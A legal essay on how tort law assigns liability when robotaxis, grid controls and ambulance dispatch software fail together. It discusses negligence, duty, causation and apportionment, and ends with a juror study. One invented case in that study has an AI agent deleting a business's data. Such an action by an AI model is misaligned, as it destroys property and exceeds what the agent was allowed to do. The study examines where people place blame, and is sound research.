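Suppose live road data would cost the dispatch operator $300,000 a year, the chance of an earthquake in any year is 2%, and the data would save two lives if one came. If we value a life at $10 million, P × L is 0.02 × 2 × $10 million, or $400,000 a year, so the operator should have bought the data.

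But suppose those two patients would die only because robotaxis were also blocking the roads. If the operator is allowed to assume clear roads, it can estimate the expected loss at close to zero, and saving the $300,000 looks reasonable. Whether the operator was careless depends almost entirely on whether it had to consider other companies' machines.

Each operator might also argue that it followed its industry's usual practice. Hand had rejected that defence in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so the captains missed weather reports that had sent other tugs into shelter. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and courts decide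 what care requires.

Common practice still counts as evidence, and it helps a defendant more when nobody sells the missing precaution. Radios were cheap in 1928, and companies have sold live traffic data for years, but a tool that simulates a grid, a robotaxi fleet and a dispatch service together would be much harder to buy. A company's own specification is weaker evidence of care than an industry's custom because the company wrote it.

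### Was the disaster unforeseeable?

Courts excuse a defendant for an "act of God", a natural event so extraordinary that reasonable care could not have guarded against it. In *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), English judges excused a landowner whose ornamental lakes burst after exceptional rain and swept away four bridges. In 1917 the House of Lords refused the same excuse to the Scottish town of Greenock, which had altered the course of a stream to build a children's paddling pool. The rain was exceptional too, but the judges expected anyone who interferes with a stream to prepare for such rain.

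A company that runs cars in San Francisco would have a weak defence if it argued that nobody could have foreseen an earthquake. Although nobody can predict the day, the US Geological Survey has put the chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Bay Area between 2014 and 2043 at 72%.

Record demand for electricity can still be foreseeable. In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri left much of Texas without power for days in freezing weather, and more than 240 people died. *Texas Courts Cold as Ice to Winter Storm Uri Victims* (Curriden, 2026) reports that a lawyer for the energy companies called the storm unprecedented. But in 2025 the Supreme Court of Texas, in *In re Oncor Electric Delivery Co. LLC*, considered the peak demand foreseeable, at least on the facts the victims alleged. The winter peak in January 2018 had been 65,915 MW, and the grid operator expected it to grow by 1,000 to 3,000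 MW a year. Three years of such growth gives a range of 68,915 to 74,915 MW, which includes the storm's peak of 69,692 MW.

The sudden-emergency doctrine protects people who have to react to a danger they did not create. A court judges them by what a reasonable person would have done with as little time to act. In 1941 a New York court excused a taxi driver who jumped out of his moving cab to escape an armed robber, although the empty cab then hit a mother and her two children.

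The doctrine applies differently to a driverless taxi. The software may have had only a second to react, but the engineers had months to choose its fallback behaviour. The doctrine might protect a remote assistant who gave a car bad advice while hundreds of requests were waiting, but it would not protect the manager who decided how many assistants to employ.

The Texas judges made a similar distinction. When the grid operator ordered the companies that run local power lines to cut off customers "without delay", those companies had to act very quickly, and the victims alleged nothing to suggest that the companies weren't doing their best. Bad planning before the storm, or leaving the same homes without power for days afterwards, might still amount to gross negligence, which in Texas means knowingly ignoring an extreme risk. With autonomous systems, nearly every decision counts as planning,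 because designers settle in advance how the machine will react.

A defendant may also blame an event that came between its carelessness and the harm. If the event was so unforeseeable that it relieves the defendant of liability, it is called a "superseding cause". Kowert describes a case in which a railway carelessly spilled petrol in a street. The court said the railway would be liable if a smoker had lit the petrol by accident, but not if somebody had set fire to it on purpose.

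Most American courts have since become stricter with the earlier party. They now ask whether the later event was foreseeable, even if it was a crime, and tend to let a jury divide the fault. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a badly protected construction site. The car hit a worker, and boiling liquid set him on fire. No contractor could have predicted that sequence, but a proper barrier would have guarded against a car running into the site, and the court held that the "precise manner of the event need not be anticipated".

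Kowert concludes that developers will gain little by pointing out that a learning machine is unpredictable. This conclusion also weakens the legal side of Matthias's argument about the Mars rover, because a claimant in negligence has to show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not that the machine's particular decision was.

Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. It is easy to foresee that an ambulance will arrive late because cars are in the way, but not that it will arrive 23 minutes late because of a relay, a queue of requests and an old table. Claimants will argue for the broad description and defendants for the narrow one, and no rule fixes the right level of detail. The broad one seems fairer here, since the measures that would have kept the road clear don't depend on the details.

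### Must an operator foresee other companies' machines?

There is a good case that a company must allow for mistakes by other companies' autonomous systems. Drivers already have a legal duty to allow for other people's mistakes, and it would be odd to expect less of a company because the other driver is a computer. The dispatch operator would only need to know that roads can become blocked after an earthquake, not how a robotaxi works.

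There have also been warnings about some interactions. The Texas victims allege that the power-line companies cut off electricity to natural-gas facilities. Power plants burn that gas, so the cuts reduced the supply of electricity and forced further cuts. According to the victims, the companies had heard about this danger nearly ten years earlier but still kept inadequate lists of the customers they should not cut off. One company's list grew almost fivefold within a few days of the storm's arrival. If the allegations are true, the companies could have discovered the interaction by asking customers what their facilities did.

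However, an operator can't test its system against software it isn't allowed to see. Waymo declined for weeks to say even how many of its cars had stopped in San Francisco, and a robotaxi company can change how its cars behave with an overnight update. The amount of testing also grows quickly with the number of systems. Twenty systems form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, and it is easy to pick out the one that mattered after a disaster. If every operator must check every combination, each may assume that another has done it, as happened among the AI agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied.

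A reasonable middle position is to expect operators to prepare for conditions they can observe from outside, such as blocked roads, dark traffic signals and dead phone networks, whatever the cause, but not to predict what another company's code will do. On this view, the dispatch operator was probably careless to rely on travel times that assumed normal roads. The grid operator has a better defence, because cutting power to protect the lines may have been right whatever the effect on traffic.

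Each failure also changes what operators should foresee. Before 20 December 2025, a robotaxi company could dispute whether a blackout might strand hundreds of cars at once, but no company can do so now.

### When the defendant owed no duty

A court can reject a claim without asking whether anyone was careless if it finds that the defendant owed the victim no duty. Courts have done this repeatedly after blackouts.

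On 13 July 1977 most of New York City lost power for 25 hours. Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant in Queens, had no running water because an electric pump supplied it. On the second day he went to the basement to fetch water, fell on the dark, defective stairs and was hurt. He had a contract with Con Edison for electricity in his apartment, but the landlord had the contract for the stairs.

In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co* (1985), the New York Court of Appeals rejected Strauss's injury claim against Con Edison, even though the utility had been grossly negligent. After lightning struck the system, an employee had failed to follow instructions to cut off some customers to save the rest. A jury had already awarded damages to a grocery chain that was a Con Edison customer. The majority accepted that Strauss's injury might have been foreseeable but held that foreseeability doesn't create a duty.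 It said courts must also limit liability to protect defendants from "crushing" exposure. Because millions of people were affected, it limited Con Edison's duty to its contractual relationships.

Judge Bernard Meyer dissented, arguing that Con Edison had never shown that the claims would ruin it and that a utility can spread such losses through its customers' bills. His criticism is persuasive, since the majority assumed the size of the danger without evidence. But the majority did give the courts a clear rule, which New York judges still use. In a decision reported in New York Appellate Digest (2015), a man who part-owned his building through a housing cooperative lost because the contract with Con Edison belonged to the cooperative and not to him.

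Even paying customers can recover only some of their losses. In *Lilpan Food Corp. v. Consolidated Edison Co*, as summarised by LexPlug, a shop could not claim for looting during the blackout, although it might have claimed for spoiled food. The New York Court of Appeals (1985) also refused to make Con Edison share the city's liability for an injury, because that would have defeated the purpose of the Strauss rule.

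Under this rule, the family in the ambulance case would probably lose against the grid operator, because the patient had no contract for the traffic signals. The family would have less trouble suing the robotaxi company, because people who put cars on the road owe a duty to other road users even without a contract. A city's dispatch service might have partial protection. In California, for example, public rescue services are liable for emergency work only if they acted in bad faith or with gross negligence.

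### The Texas winter storm cases

About 31,600 people and businesses sued more than 220 energy companies over Winter Storm Uri, Curriden reports. By February 2026, five years after the storm, no case had gone to trial and the lawyers had not questioned any witnesses under oath.

| Defendants | What the courts decided | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, which runs the grid | It is immune from suit (2023) | The state courts are closed to these claims |
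| Natural-gas companies | Their conduct was too remote from the customers (2023) | The trial judge dismissed the claims |
| Power generators | They owed retail customers no duty to keep supplying power (2023) | The claims ended in March 2026 |
| Companies that run the power lines | Nuisance claims fail, but victims may restate their claim of gross negligence (2025) | The restated claim was before the trial judge in February 2026 |

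In *CPS Energy v. Electric Reliability Council of Texas*, the Supreme Court of Texas held that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) has sovereign immunity, the state's protection from being sued without its consent, although it is a private non-profit company. A city-owned utility had alleged that ERCOT kept prices at the maximum for 32 hours too long and overcharged the market by $16 billion. The majority reasoned that ERCOT is an arm of the state because the state's utility commission has complete authority over its budget and operations. It also held that complaints about how ERCOT does its job must go to the commission first.

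All nine judges agreed about the commission, but four of them rejected ERCOT's immunity. In their dissent, available on FindLaw, they pointed out that no statute makes ERCOT part of the government. Despite the decision, a bankruptcy judge left one claim of gross negligence against ERCOT standing in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Grid Didn’t Take Entrust’s Customer Contracts, Judge Rules* (2025).

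The generators won for a different reason. Texas broke up its electricity monopolies about 20 years before the storm, so generators no longer sell power to households. An appeals court in Houston found no Texas authority requiring generators to keep supplying the grid for those households' benefit, and left it to the legislature to create such a duty. Justice Peter Kelly dissented when the full court declined to rehear the case, the Texas First Court of Appeals' *In Re Luminant Generation Company LLC* (2024). He argued that the absence of a precedent is not a rule against the claim, and that judges should let duties develop when the legislature rearranges an industry. In March 2026 the state's highest court ended the cases against the generators without giving reasons, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Four of the court's nine judges took no part.

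Kelly's argument matters for autonomous systems, which also put new companies between people who need a service and those who provide it. If every new arrangement starts without duties, companies can reduce their liability by splitting one job among several firms.

The claim against the power-line companies survives, but it is hard to prove. The companies were legally required to follow ERCOT's rules. The Supreme Court of Texas held that if those rules plausibly required what a company did, and the company followed them, a court should presume that it was not indifferent to people's safety. The victims must therefore allege that the companies could have reduced the harm while still obeying the rules. The court limited this presumption to claims of gross negligence. The presumption can cover guidelines that aren't legally binding, but a robotaxi company would probably struggle to rely on a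 specification it wrote itself.

Because the courts decided these questions from the written complaints alone, the victims never saw the companies' internal records. That is a serious problem when many systems fail together, since outsiders usually need those records to work out what each system did. In February 2026 the power-line companies were planning another appeal, which could delay any trial by about two years. *Court tosses investment firm's Winter Storm Uri claims* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the Houston appeals court also dismissed the claims of a firm set up to buy and pursue such claims.

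### Lost wages and lost business

People who lose only money usually have the weakest claims. Courts in England and most American states seldom allow a negligence claim for "pure economic loss", a financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. In *Beck v. FMC Corp.*, which the New York Court of Appeals cited in *Strauss*, an explosion cut the power to a car plant, and the workers could not recover the day's pay they lost.

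The line between losses that can be recovered and those that can't can be fine, as in the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972). A contractor carelessly dug through a cable and cut off power to a steelworks for over 14 hours. The owners recovered £368 for the metal ruined in the furnace and £400 for the profit they would have made on it, but nothing for the £1,767 they would have earned on four more batches they had no power to melt.

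The usual justification for this rule is that one careless act can cost thousands of people a little money each, and courts would struggle to decide where liability should stop. Under the rule, a San Francisco restaurant that lost an evening's customers because robotaxis blocked its street would probably get nothing. The rule varies by country. Spanish law has no general bar of this kind, which helps companies like Repsol that are claiming for lost production after the Iberian blackout.

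### California's strict liability for wildfires

California has a much stricter rule than New York or Texas when a power line starts a fire. The utility must pay for the property that burns even if it took every reasonable precaution. The state's constitution requires compensation when a public use damages private property, and the courts treat a privately owned utility's lines as a public use. They reason that everyone who benefits from electricity should share the cost of the damage, as Judge Meyer argued in Strauss.

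The consequences also partly support the New York majority. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing wildfire claims that it estimated could exceed $30 billion. It survived and kept running the grid. But the assumption that customers share the cost doesn't always hold, because a utility needs permission to raise its prices. In 2017 the state's utility commission refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric recover $379 million from its customers for fires ten years earlier.

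This form of strict liability covers damage to property but not deaths or injuries, for which victims have to rely on other claims. It also doesn't help victims of power cuts. In *Gantner v. PG&E* (2023), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim over blackouts that the company had ordered to prevent fires. The plaintiff argued that years of poor maintenance had made them necessary, but the court held that the claim would interfere with the commission's supervision. PG&E therefore owed no damages for the blackouts, although it can be liable for heavy damages when a neglected power line starts a fire.

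### When products are dangerous only in combination

A victim can also claim that a product was defective. This claim concerns the product rather than how careful the company was, although the two overlap. In the United States, a victim who alleges a design defect usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Alternative designs could include a robotaxi that pulls over to the kerb before it requests help, or dispatch software that warns users that its travel times predate the earthquake.

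This is harder to apply when each product works on its own and the danger comes from combining them. American courts have dealt with a similar problem in asbestos cases. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), a company had sold pumps and valves to the US Navy, and sailors breathed in asbestos from insulation and seals that other firms supplied. The California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer isn't liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it took a substantial part in creating the dangerous combination. The US Supreme Court was stricter in a 2019 maritime case, *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*. It required a manufacturer to warn users if its product needs a part that the manufacturer knows makes the combined product dangerous, and users probably won't realise the danger.

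The robotaxi company couldn't rely on O'Neil, because its own cars held up the ambulance for 9 minutes. The family would still have to show that the better design would have saved the patient. If the delays were independent, the family can show this only for the robotaxis, the one system that passes the but-for test.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that tort law needs only targeted changes to deal with AI, and that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would help victims, because American manufacturers are liable for such defects however careful they were. A manufacturing defect normally means that a product departs from its intended design, so the approach works well if a company meant to include pictures of dark junctions and left them out by mistake. But if the company deliberately trained its cars only on ordinary days, the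 gap looks more like a design choice, and the victim would again have to propose a better design.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) makes several of these claims easier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after that date, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. But if a later software update substantially modifies an old car, the law treats the car as a new product from the day of the update.

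The directive imposes liability without fault and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It also covers digital services that a product needs to work, such as the traffic data supplied to a navigation system. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not for pure economic loss.

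A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take several circumstances into account, and three of them bear directly on systems that fail together:

- whether the product can keep learning after its sale, and what effect that has;
- how other products that people can be expected to use with it may foreseeably affect it;
- whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, as with the TCAS units over Überlingen.

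The provision about other products is the closest the directive comes to addressing emergent failure. It would cover a navigation system that malfunctions because of a connected phone. It is less clear that anyone "uses" a robotaxi together with an ambulance service's software, and the provision covers only other products' effects on the product in question, not its effects on them. The directive's preamble is more helpful on lost connections, stating that a product that relies on internet access and becomes unsafe without it could be defective.

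The victim must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive reduces that burden as follows.

1. If the victim presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets, but secrecy alone is no longer a reason to refuse.

2. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

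3. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.

4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect or a causal link, or both, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, a robotaxi maker could use its logs to show that its car had parked legally.

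The last presumption might help the patient's family a great deal, because evidence about how three systems interacted is very complex. But it may not help against the makers of the dispatch software. If a court knows that the other two delays alone reached 15 minutes, it isn't obviously likely that the third caused the death. The outcome would then depend on national law's test of causation, which the directive leaves open.

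Manufacturers still have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. This standard is demanding because it depends on what anybody could have discovered, not on what the industry usually checks. For an emergent failure, a manufacturer would have to argue that no feasible simulation of the systems together would have revealed it. The directive lets member states withdraw this defence in some circumstances.

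If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them. A company can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that somebody else's act or omission also contributed. But the directive applies to manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. An operator that only bought and ran a system isn't liable under it, so a claim that the operator employed too few remote assistants would still require proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

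Electricity also counts as a product. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a network operator liable under the old directive when excess voltage damaged household appliances. A household whose equipment burned out in a similar surge could make the same argument, but a blackout is harder to describe as a defective product because no electricity was delivered.

### Will the logs exist?

Disclosure is useful only if a company has kept records. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them to log events automatically, so that the logs help to identify dangerous situations and monitor how the system works. Makers and operators must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI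 built into regulated products.

The Act's logging duties might not apply to any of the three systems in the ambulance case, even though its list of high-risk uses includes AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, and safety components in road traffic and electricity supply. The grid controller follows fixed rules that people wrote, so it probably isn't AI under the Act. The same may be true of a simple route search over a table of travel times. The robotaxis do use AI, but cars are covered instead by the EU's vehicle-approval rules, which have their own requirements for recording data.

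Six months is also short compared with the three years that the Product Liability Directive gives a victim to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. By the time the victim sues, a company may have lawfully deleted its logs. A court can order it to hand over only the evidence it has, so the presumption for failing to disclose might not apply. A family that suspects several systems should therefore write to every operator within weeks and ask it to preserve its records, even those whose part in the delay is not yet clear.

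## How does tort law divide the loss among several parties?

Suppose the family obtains those records, and a court finds that all three operators owed the patient a duty of care and breached it. The court must then decide which of them legally caused the death, how much fault each bears, and who pays if one of them has run out of money. American states follow different rules, so the amount a family receives for the same accident can vary greatly by state. The examples below assume a loss of $1,000,000.

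### When a loss can be split

Harm is divisible if a court has a reasonable way to work out which part of it each defendant caused. Schachtman Law quotes the standard example from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, in which two people shoot a man, one in the arm and the other in the leg. Each pays for the wound he made. (Restatements are summaries of American case law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and lawyers. Courts often follow them but don't have to.)

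Delay can cause divisible harm. If the patient had survived, and every minute of delay had added $10,000 to the hospital bill, the 23 minutes would have cost $230,000. The fleet operator would owe $90,000, the dispatch operator $80,000 and the grid operator $60,000, and nobody would need to compare their carelessness. A death is indivisible, because no part of it can be attributed to the fleet's 9 minutes rather than the grid's 6.

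The losses from a long blackout can be partly divisible. Suppose a factory lost €10,000 for every hour without power, and mistakes in restarting the grid added three hours. The party that made those mistakes would owe at most €30,000, while the party that caused the collapse might owe for every hour.

American courts used to require the injured person to prove how much of the harm each defendant had caused. Schachtman Law describes how this burden moved to the defendants during the twentieth century, so a defendant that can't show how much of the harm it caused may have to pay for all of it. The change helps people harmed by autonomous systems, because the companies hold the logs.

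### Proving causation against several careless parties

If the delays are independent, only the robotaxi fleet passes the but-for test, so the grid and dispatch operators would each ask the court to dismiss the claim against them. Courts have made several exceptions to the test, but most deal with a different problem, where the claimant can't prove who caused the harm.

The exception closest to the ambulance case is a Wisconsin decision, *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (Owen, 1927). Sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with a second fire, which nobody could trace, 940 feet from the claimant's property. The combined fire destroyed the property, as either fire would have done alone. Justice Owen held the railway liable for the entire loss. He reasoned that if each of two wrongdoers could escape liability by pointing to the other's fire, the innocent owner would get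 nothing.

Owen accepted that a defendant might avoid liability if the other fire had started naturally, for example from lightning, or was so large that it engulfed the defendant's. The defendant would have to prove this, and the railway hadn't tried. After an earthquake, if fallen masonry would have held up the ambulance for 15 minutes anyway, the robotaxi company could compare the masonry to lightning. But not everyone accepts this limit on liability. The first *Restatement of Torts*, from 1934, let a jury hold a careless defendant responsible even if nobody was to blame for the other force.

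Kingston doesn't quite fit the ambulance case, because each fire was enough on its own to cause the harm, while no single delay was. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* gives a closer example, in which three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain and it rolls off the edge. Any two of them could have pushed it over, but none could have done so alone. The Restatement counts all three as causes, using reasoning much like the NESS test.

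Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, warns that this approach could make people liable when their conduct was neither necessary for the harm nor enough to produce it. The grid's and the dispatch system's delays fit that description exactly. The approach is easiest to defend if the fatal delay was 14 minutes, because any two systems' delays would then have been enough to cause the death, none would pass the but-for test, and the family would otherwise get nothing. If the fatal delay was 15 minutes, the family can already claim from the robotaxi company. The company would then gain more from this approach than the family would, because it could share the damages with the other parties.

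In *Summers v. Tice* (Carter, 1948), the California Supreme Court decided who was liable when two people were negligent but only one of them had caused the injury. Two men hunting quail fired toward a third member of their party, who was in plain view, and a pellet hit him in the eye. It could have come from only one gun, but he couldn't prove which. The court held that because both men had been negligent and had left him unable to prove who shot him, each had to prove that he hadn't caused the injury. Neither did, so each was liable for all of it.

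This reasoning would help if two robotaxi companies had both left cars in the road, and witnesses remembered only that one of the cars had blocked the ambulance. It doesn't help where the records show that everyone contributed. The victim in Summers also sued everybody who could have fired the shot, which is much harder after a disaster involving dozens of companies.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (Mosk, 1980), the California court relaxed that requirement by four votes to three. Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy alleged that it had given them cancer. About 200 companies had made DES, and the women couldn't identify which one had made the drug their mothers took. The court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold, with each maker paying in proportion to its market share. Richardson objected in dissent that the women could win damages "without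 any proof that any defendant caused or even probably caused" their injuries.

The court later narrowed the rule. In 1985 it decided that a company with 10% of national sales did not have a substantial share of the market, and in 1988 that each maker owed damages only in proportion to its market share. Market share is a sensible way to divide the loss when the products are interchangeable. It might help if several factories had made the same faulty relay and a fire had destroyed the label identifying the maker. It is no use for comparing a relay with a robotaxi, since the number of cars a company runs doesn't show how much a power cut delayed an ambulance.

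English judges made their own exception in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Doctors couldn't tell whose asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held that a worker needed to prove only that an employer had materially increased the risk. In 2006 the judges decided that each employer owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to the risk it had created, but within months Parliament made each employer liable for the whole loss again in mesothelioma cases.

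The judges in Fairchild were responding to a gap in medical knowledge, so the case may not help with interacting systems, even though every employer had added to the danger. In the ambulance case, the family knows how long each delay lasted, but two of the delays made no difference on their own. If the logs had disappeared, a lawyer might try to extend Fairchild to operators that had each made a fatal delay more likely. The attempt would probably fail, because English courts have kept the exception narrow and lost records are a different problem from a gap in science.

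### How a court sets the shares

When several careless parties have caused an indivisible harm, an American jury usually assigns each of them a percentage of the fault. The *Restatement (Third)* volume on apportionment (Powers and Green, 2000) recommends weighing the strength of the causal connection between each party's risky conduct and the harm, and the nature of that conduct, including whether the party knew about the risk, was indifferent to it or meant to do harm.

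Suppose the jury assigns 50% to the fleet operator, whose managers had ignored a warning that the cars might all ask for help at once. It assigns 30% to the dispatch operator for refusing to pay for live road data, and 20% to the grid operator for never telling the city which signals would go dark. These percentages differ from any calculation based on the delays alone:

| Basis for the shares | Fleet | Dispatch | Grid |
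|---|---|---|---|
| Fault found by the jury | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Minutes of delay | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| Shapley value, independent delays | 67% | 17% | 17% |

The jury may divide the loss differently, because minutes and Shapley shares take no account of warnings or costs. According to UBC Wiki's *Apportionment of liability*, Canadian courts divide the loss by how far each party departed from the standard of care, not by the "relative causal potency" of what it did. English judges consider both, but *The Causal Potency Criterion* observes that scholars usually just list the factors that judges use.

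The Canadian rule is easier to apply when many systems fail together, because a court can compare how careless the companies were without settling every detail of how their systems interacted. The court still needs to understand the interaction well enough to decide which companies caused the harm. The American approach gives a company one more way to reduce its share, because it can dispute the causal model again when the court divides the loss.

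The jury assigns no percentage of fault to the earthquake, even though it set off all three delays, because juries divide fault only among people and organisations. Jurors may conclude that an operator did nothing wrong given the disaster, but they can't assign 40% of the damages to the earthquake to reduce what the operators at fault owe.

The jury can also assign a share of the fault to the injured person. If the patient had waited before calling for help, the jury might put 10% of the fault on the patient. Under comparative fault, the family's award would fall by 10%, to $900,000. Maryland and a few other states keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault by the victim bars the whole claim. Many states reduce the award in proportion to the victim's fault but bar the claim once that share reaches 50% or 51%. The rest of this example assumes that the patient did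 nothing wrong.

### If the grid operator is bankrupt

The amount the family receives depends on the liability rule and each party's ability to pay, as well as the jury's percentages. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. If the grid operator can't pay its 20%, or $200,000, the family gets $500,000 from the fleet operator and $300,000 from the dispatch operator, and loses the remaining $200,000.

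Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full $1,000,000 from either solvent operator. That operator can then claim contribution, which is repayment of what it paid on the others' behalf. If the fleet operator pays first, it recovers $300,000 from the dispatch operator but nothing from the insolvent grid operator, and bears $700,000. If the dispatch operator pays first, it recovers $500,000 from the fleet operator and bears the other $500,000.

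Some states remove this element of luck by dividing the bankrupt party's share among the solvent parties in proportion to their fault. The fleet and dispatch operators split the missing $200,000 in the ratio of 50 to 30, so the fleet operator pays another $125,000 and the dispatch operator another $75,000.

Other states, such as Texas, use a threshold. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault is more than 50%. The fleet operator's share is exactly 50%, so under this rule it would have only several liability, for its own half of the loss.

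| Rule | Fleet operator finally pays | Dispatch operator finally pays | Family receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $500,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| Joint and several, fleet operator pays first | $700,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several, dispatch operator pays first | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several, with reallocation | $625,000 | $375,000 | $1,000,000 |
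| Joint and several only from 51% | $500,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 |

California combines the first two rules. Defendants there are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as the financial support the patient would have given the family, but only severally liable for non-economic losses, such as the loss of the patient's love and companionship. If $400,000 of the loss were economic, the family could recover all of that and 80% of the other $600,000, a total of $880,000.

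A threshold makes a large sum depend on the difference between 50% and 51% fault, which no juror could reliably judge. If the jury had put 51% on the fleet operator and 19% on the grid operator, the family could have collected the full $1,000,000 from the fleet operator.

Thresholds also make it matter who counts as one party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold. Companies that aren't employer and employee can each fall below a threshold. If one firm wrote the robotaxis' software and another ran the cars, a jury might give them 30% each, and neither would reach a 51% threshold.

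The main objection to joint and several liability is that a slightly careless company may have to pay almost everything because it has money. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a defendant with 1% of the fault who can be made to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss. Reallocation only partly answers this objection. If the insolvent grid operator bore 90% of the fault and the other two operators 5% each, those two would each pay $500,000.

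But somebody has to bear the missing share, and under several liability it is the family, which is not at fault. Several liability also becomes riskier for victims as the number of systems grows. If ten operators each bear 10% of the fault, the family has to find, sue and defeat all ten to recover the whole loss. Under joint and several liability, it can recover the whole loss from one, and the companies, which have the logs, can argue among themselves about their shares. Carter likewise said in Summers that wrongdoers "should be left to work out between themselves any apportionment". Joint and several liability with reallocation seems the fairest of these rules for failures that involve many companies.

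In a state with several liability, the family may prefer a narrow test of causation. Under the but-for test, the fleet operator is the only legal cause of the death and owes the full $1,000,000. Under the broader test, which courts adopted to stop wrongdoers from escaping liability, all three operators are causes, and the family can collect only $800,000 because the grid operator is bankrupt and can't pay its share.

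The law may also shield an operator from liability. Texas courts, for example, treat the state's grid operator as immune. Nguyen and colleagues note that Illinois reallocates the shares of immune parties as well as bankrupt ones, and that Utah reallocates immune parties' fault if it totals less than 40%. If the grid operator owed the patient no duty, as New York's courts would probably hold, it would normally have no share of fault to reallocate.

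A settlement also changes how much each party pays. Suppose the dispatch operator settles early for $100,000 in a state with joint and several liability. Under the Restatement's approach, the family gives up the dispatch operator's whole 30% share, so it can claim only $700,000 from the fleet operator and ends up with $800,000. Some states instead subtract only what the dispatch operator paid, so the fleet operator would owe $900,000. The Restatement's approach makes it risky for the family to settle before anybody knows how much each system contributed.

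Sharing a loss can also weaken the incentive to prevent it. Suppose a death is certain unless the fleet operator spends $600,000 on a precaution. The precaution costs less than the $1,000,000 loss, but an operator that expects to pay only half the loss, or $500,000, would save $100,000 by letting the death happen. In *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation*, Van Velthoven and Van Wijck report that rules giving each party a fraction of the loss tend to be inefficient when causes act jointly. They argue that the distinction that matters is whether the risks add up. In the ambulance case they don't, because the delay does no harm until the fifteenth minute, when the patient dies.

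### Do jurors blame the machine?

A jury can't assign fault to a machine, because a machine isn't a legal person and has no money. Jurors may still think the machine deserves some of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues tested where this blame goes in an experiment with 199 paid American participants recruited online.

Each participant judged two of four invented cases involving generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or speech. In the first, criminals cloned a woman's voice from her videos and faked a kidnapping. In the others, a man with kidney problems followed a weight-loss plan from a chatbot, an editor's AI system leaked an author's manuscript, and an AI agent deleted a business's data. The experiment had three phases:

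1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself.
2. The researchers explained that the AI system could not legally bear fault, and participants divided the fault again among the other three.
3. Participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money. A calculator on the screen showed the amounts as they made a final division.

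In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one of their cases. They blamed it more often in the leaked manuscript and deleted data cases, where the researchers had made the deploying company's conduct a cause. People who thought of everyday AI systems as having minds were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI. Some participants saw the AI as partly independent of its maker. One put 65% of the fault on the agent that deleted the data and none on the company behind it, reasoning that the company had not been directly involved.

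For the leaked manuscript, three participants each first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After learning that the AI couldn't bear fault, they reallocated its 15% in different ways. The last column applies comparative fault to a loss of $100,000, assuming both defendants can pay.

| What the participant did | Victim | Company | User | Victim receives |
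|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Increased everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Moved blame to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

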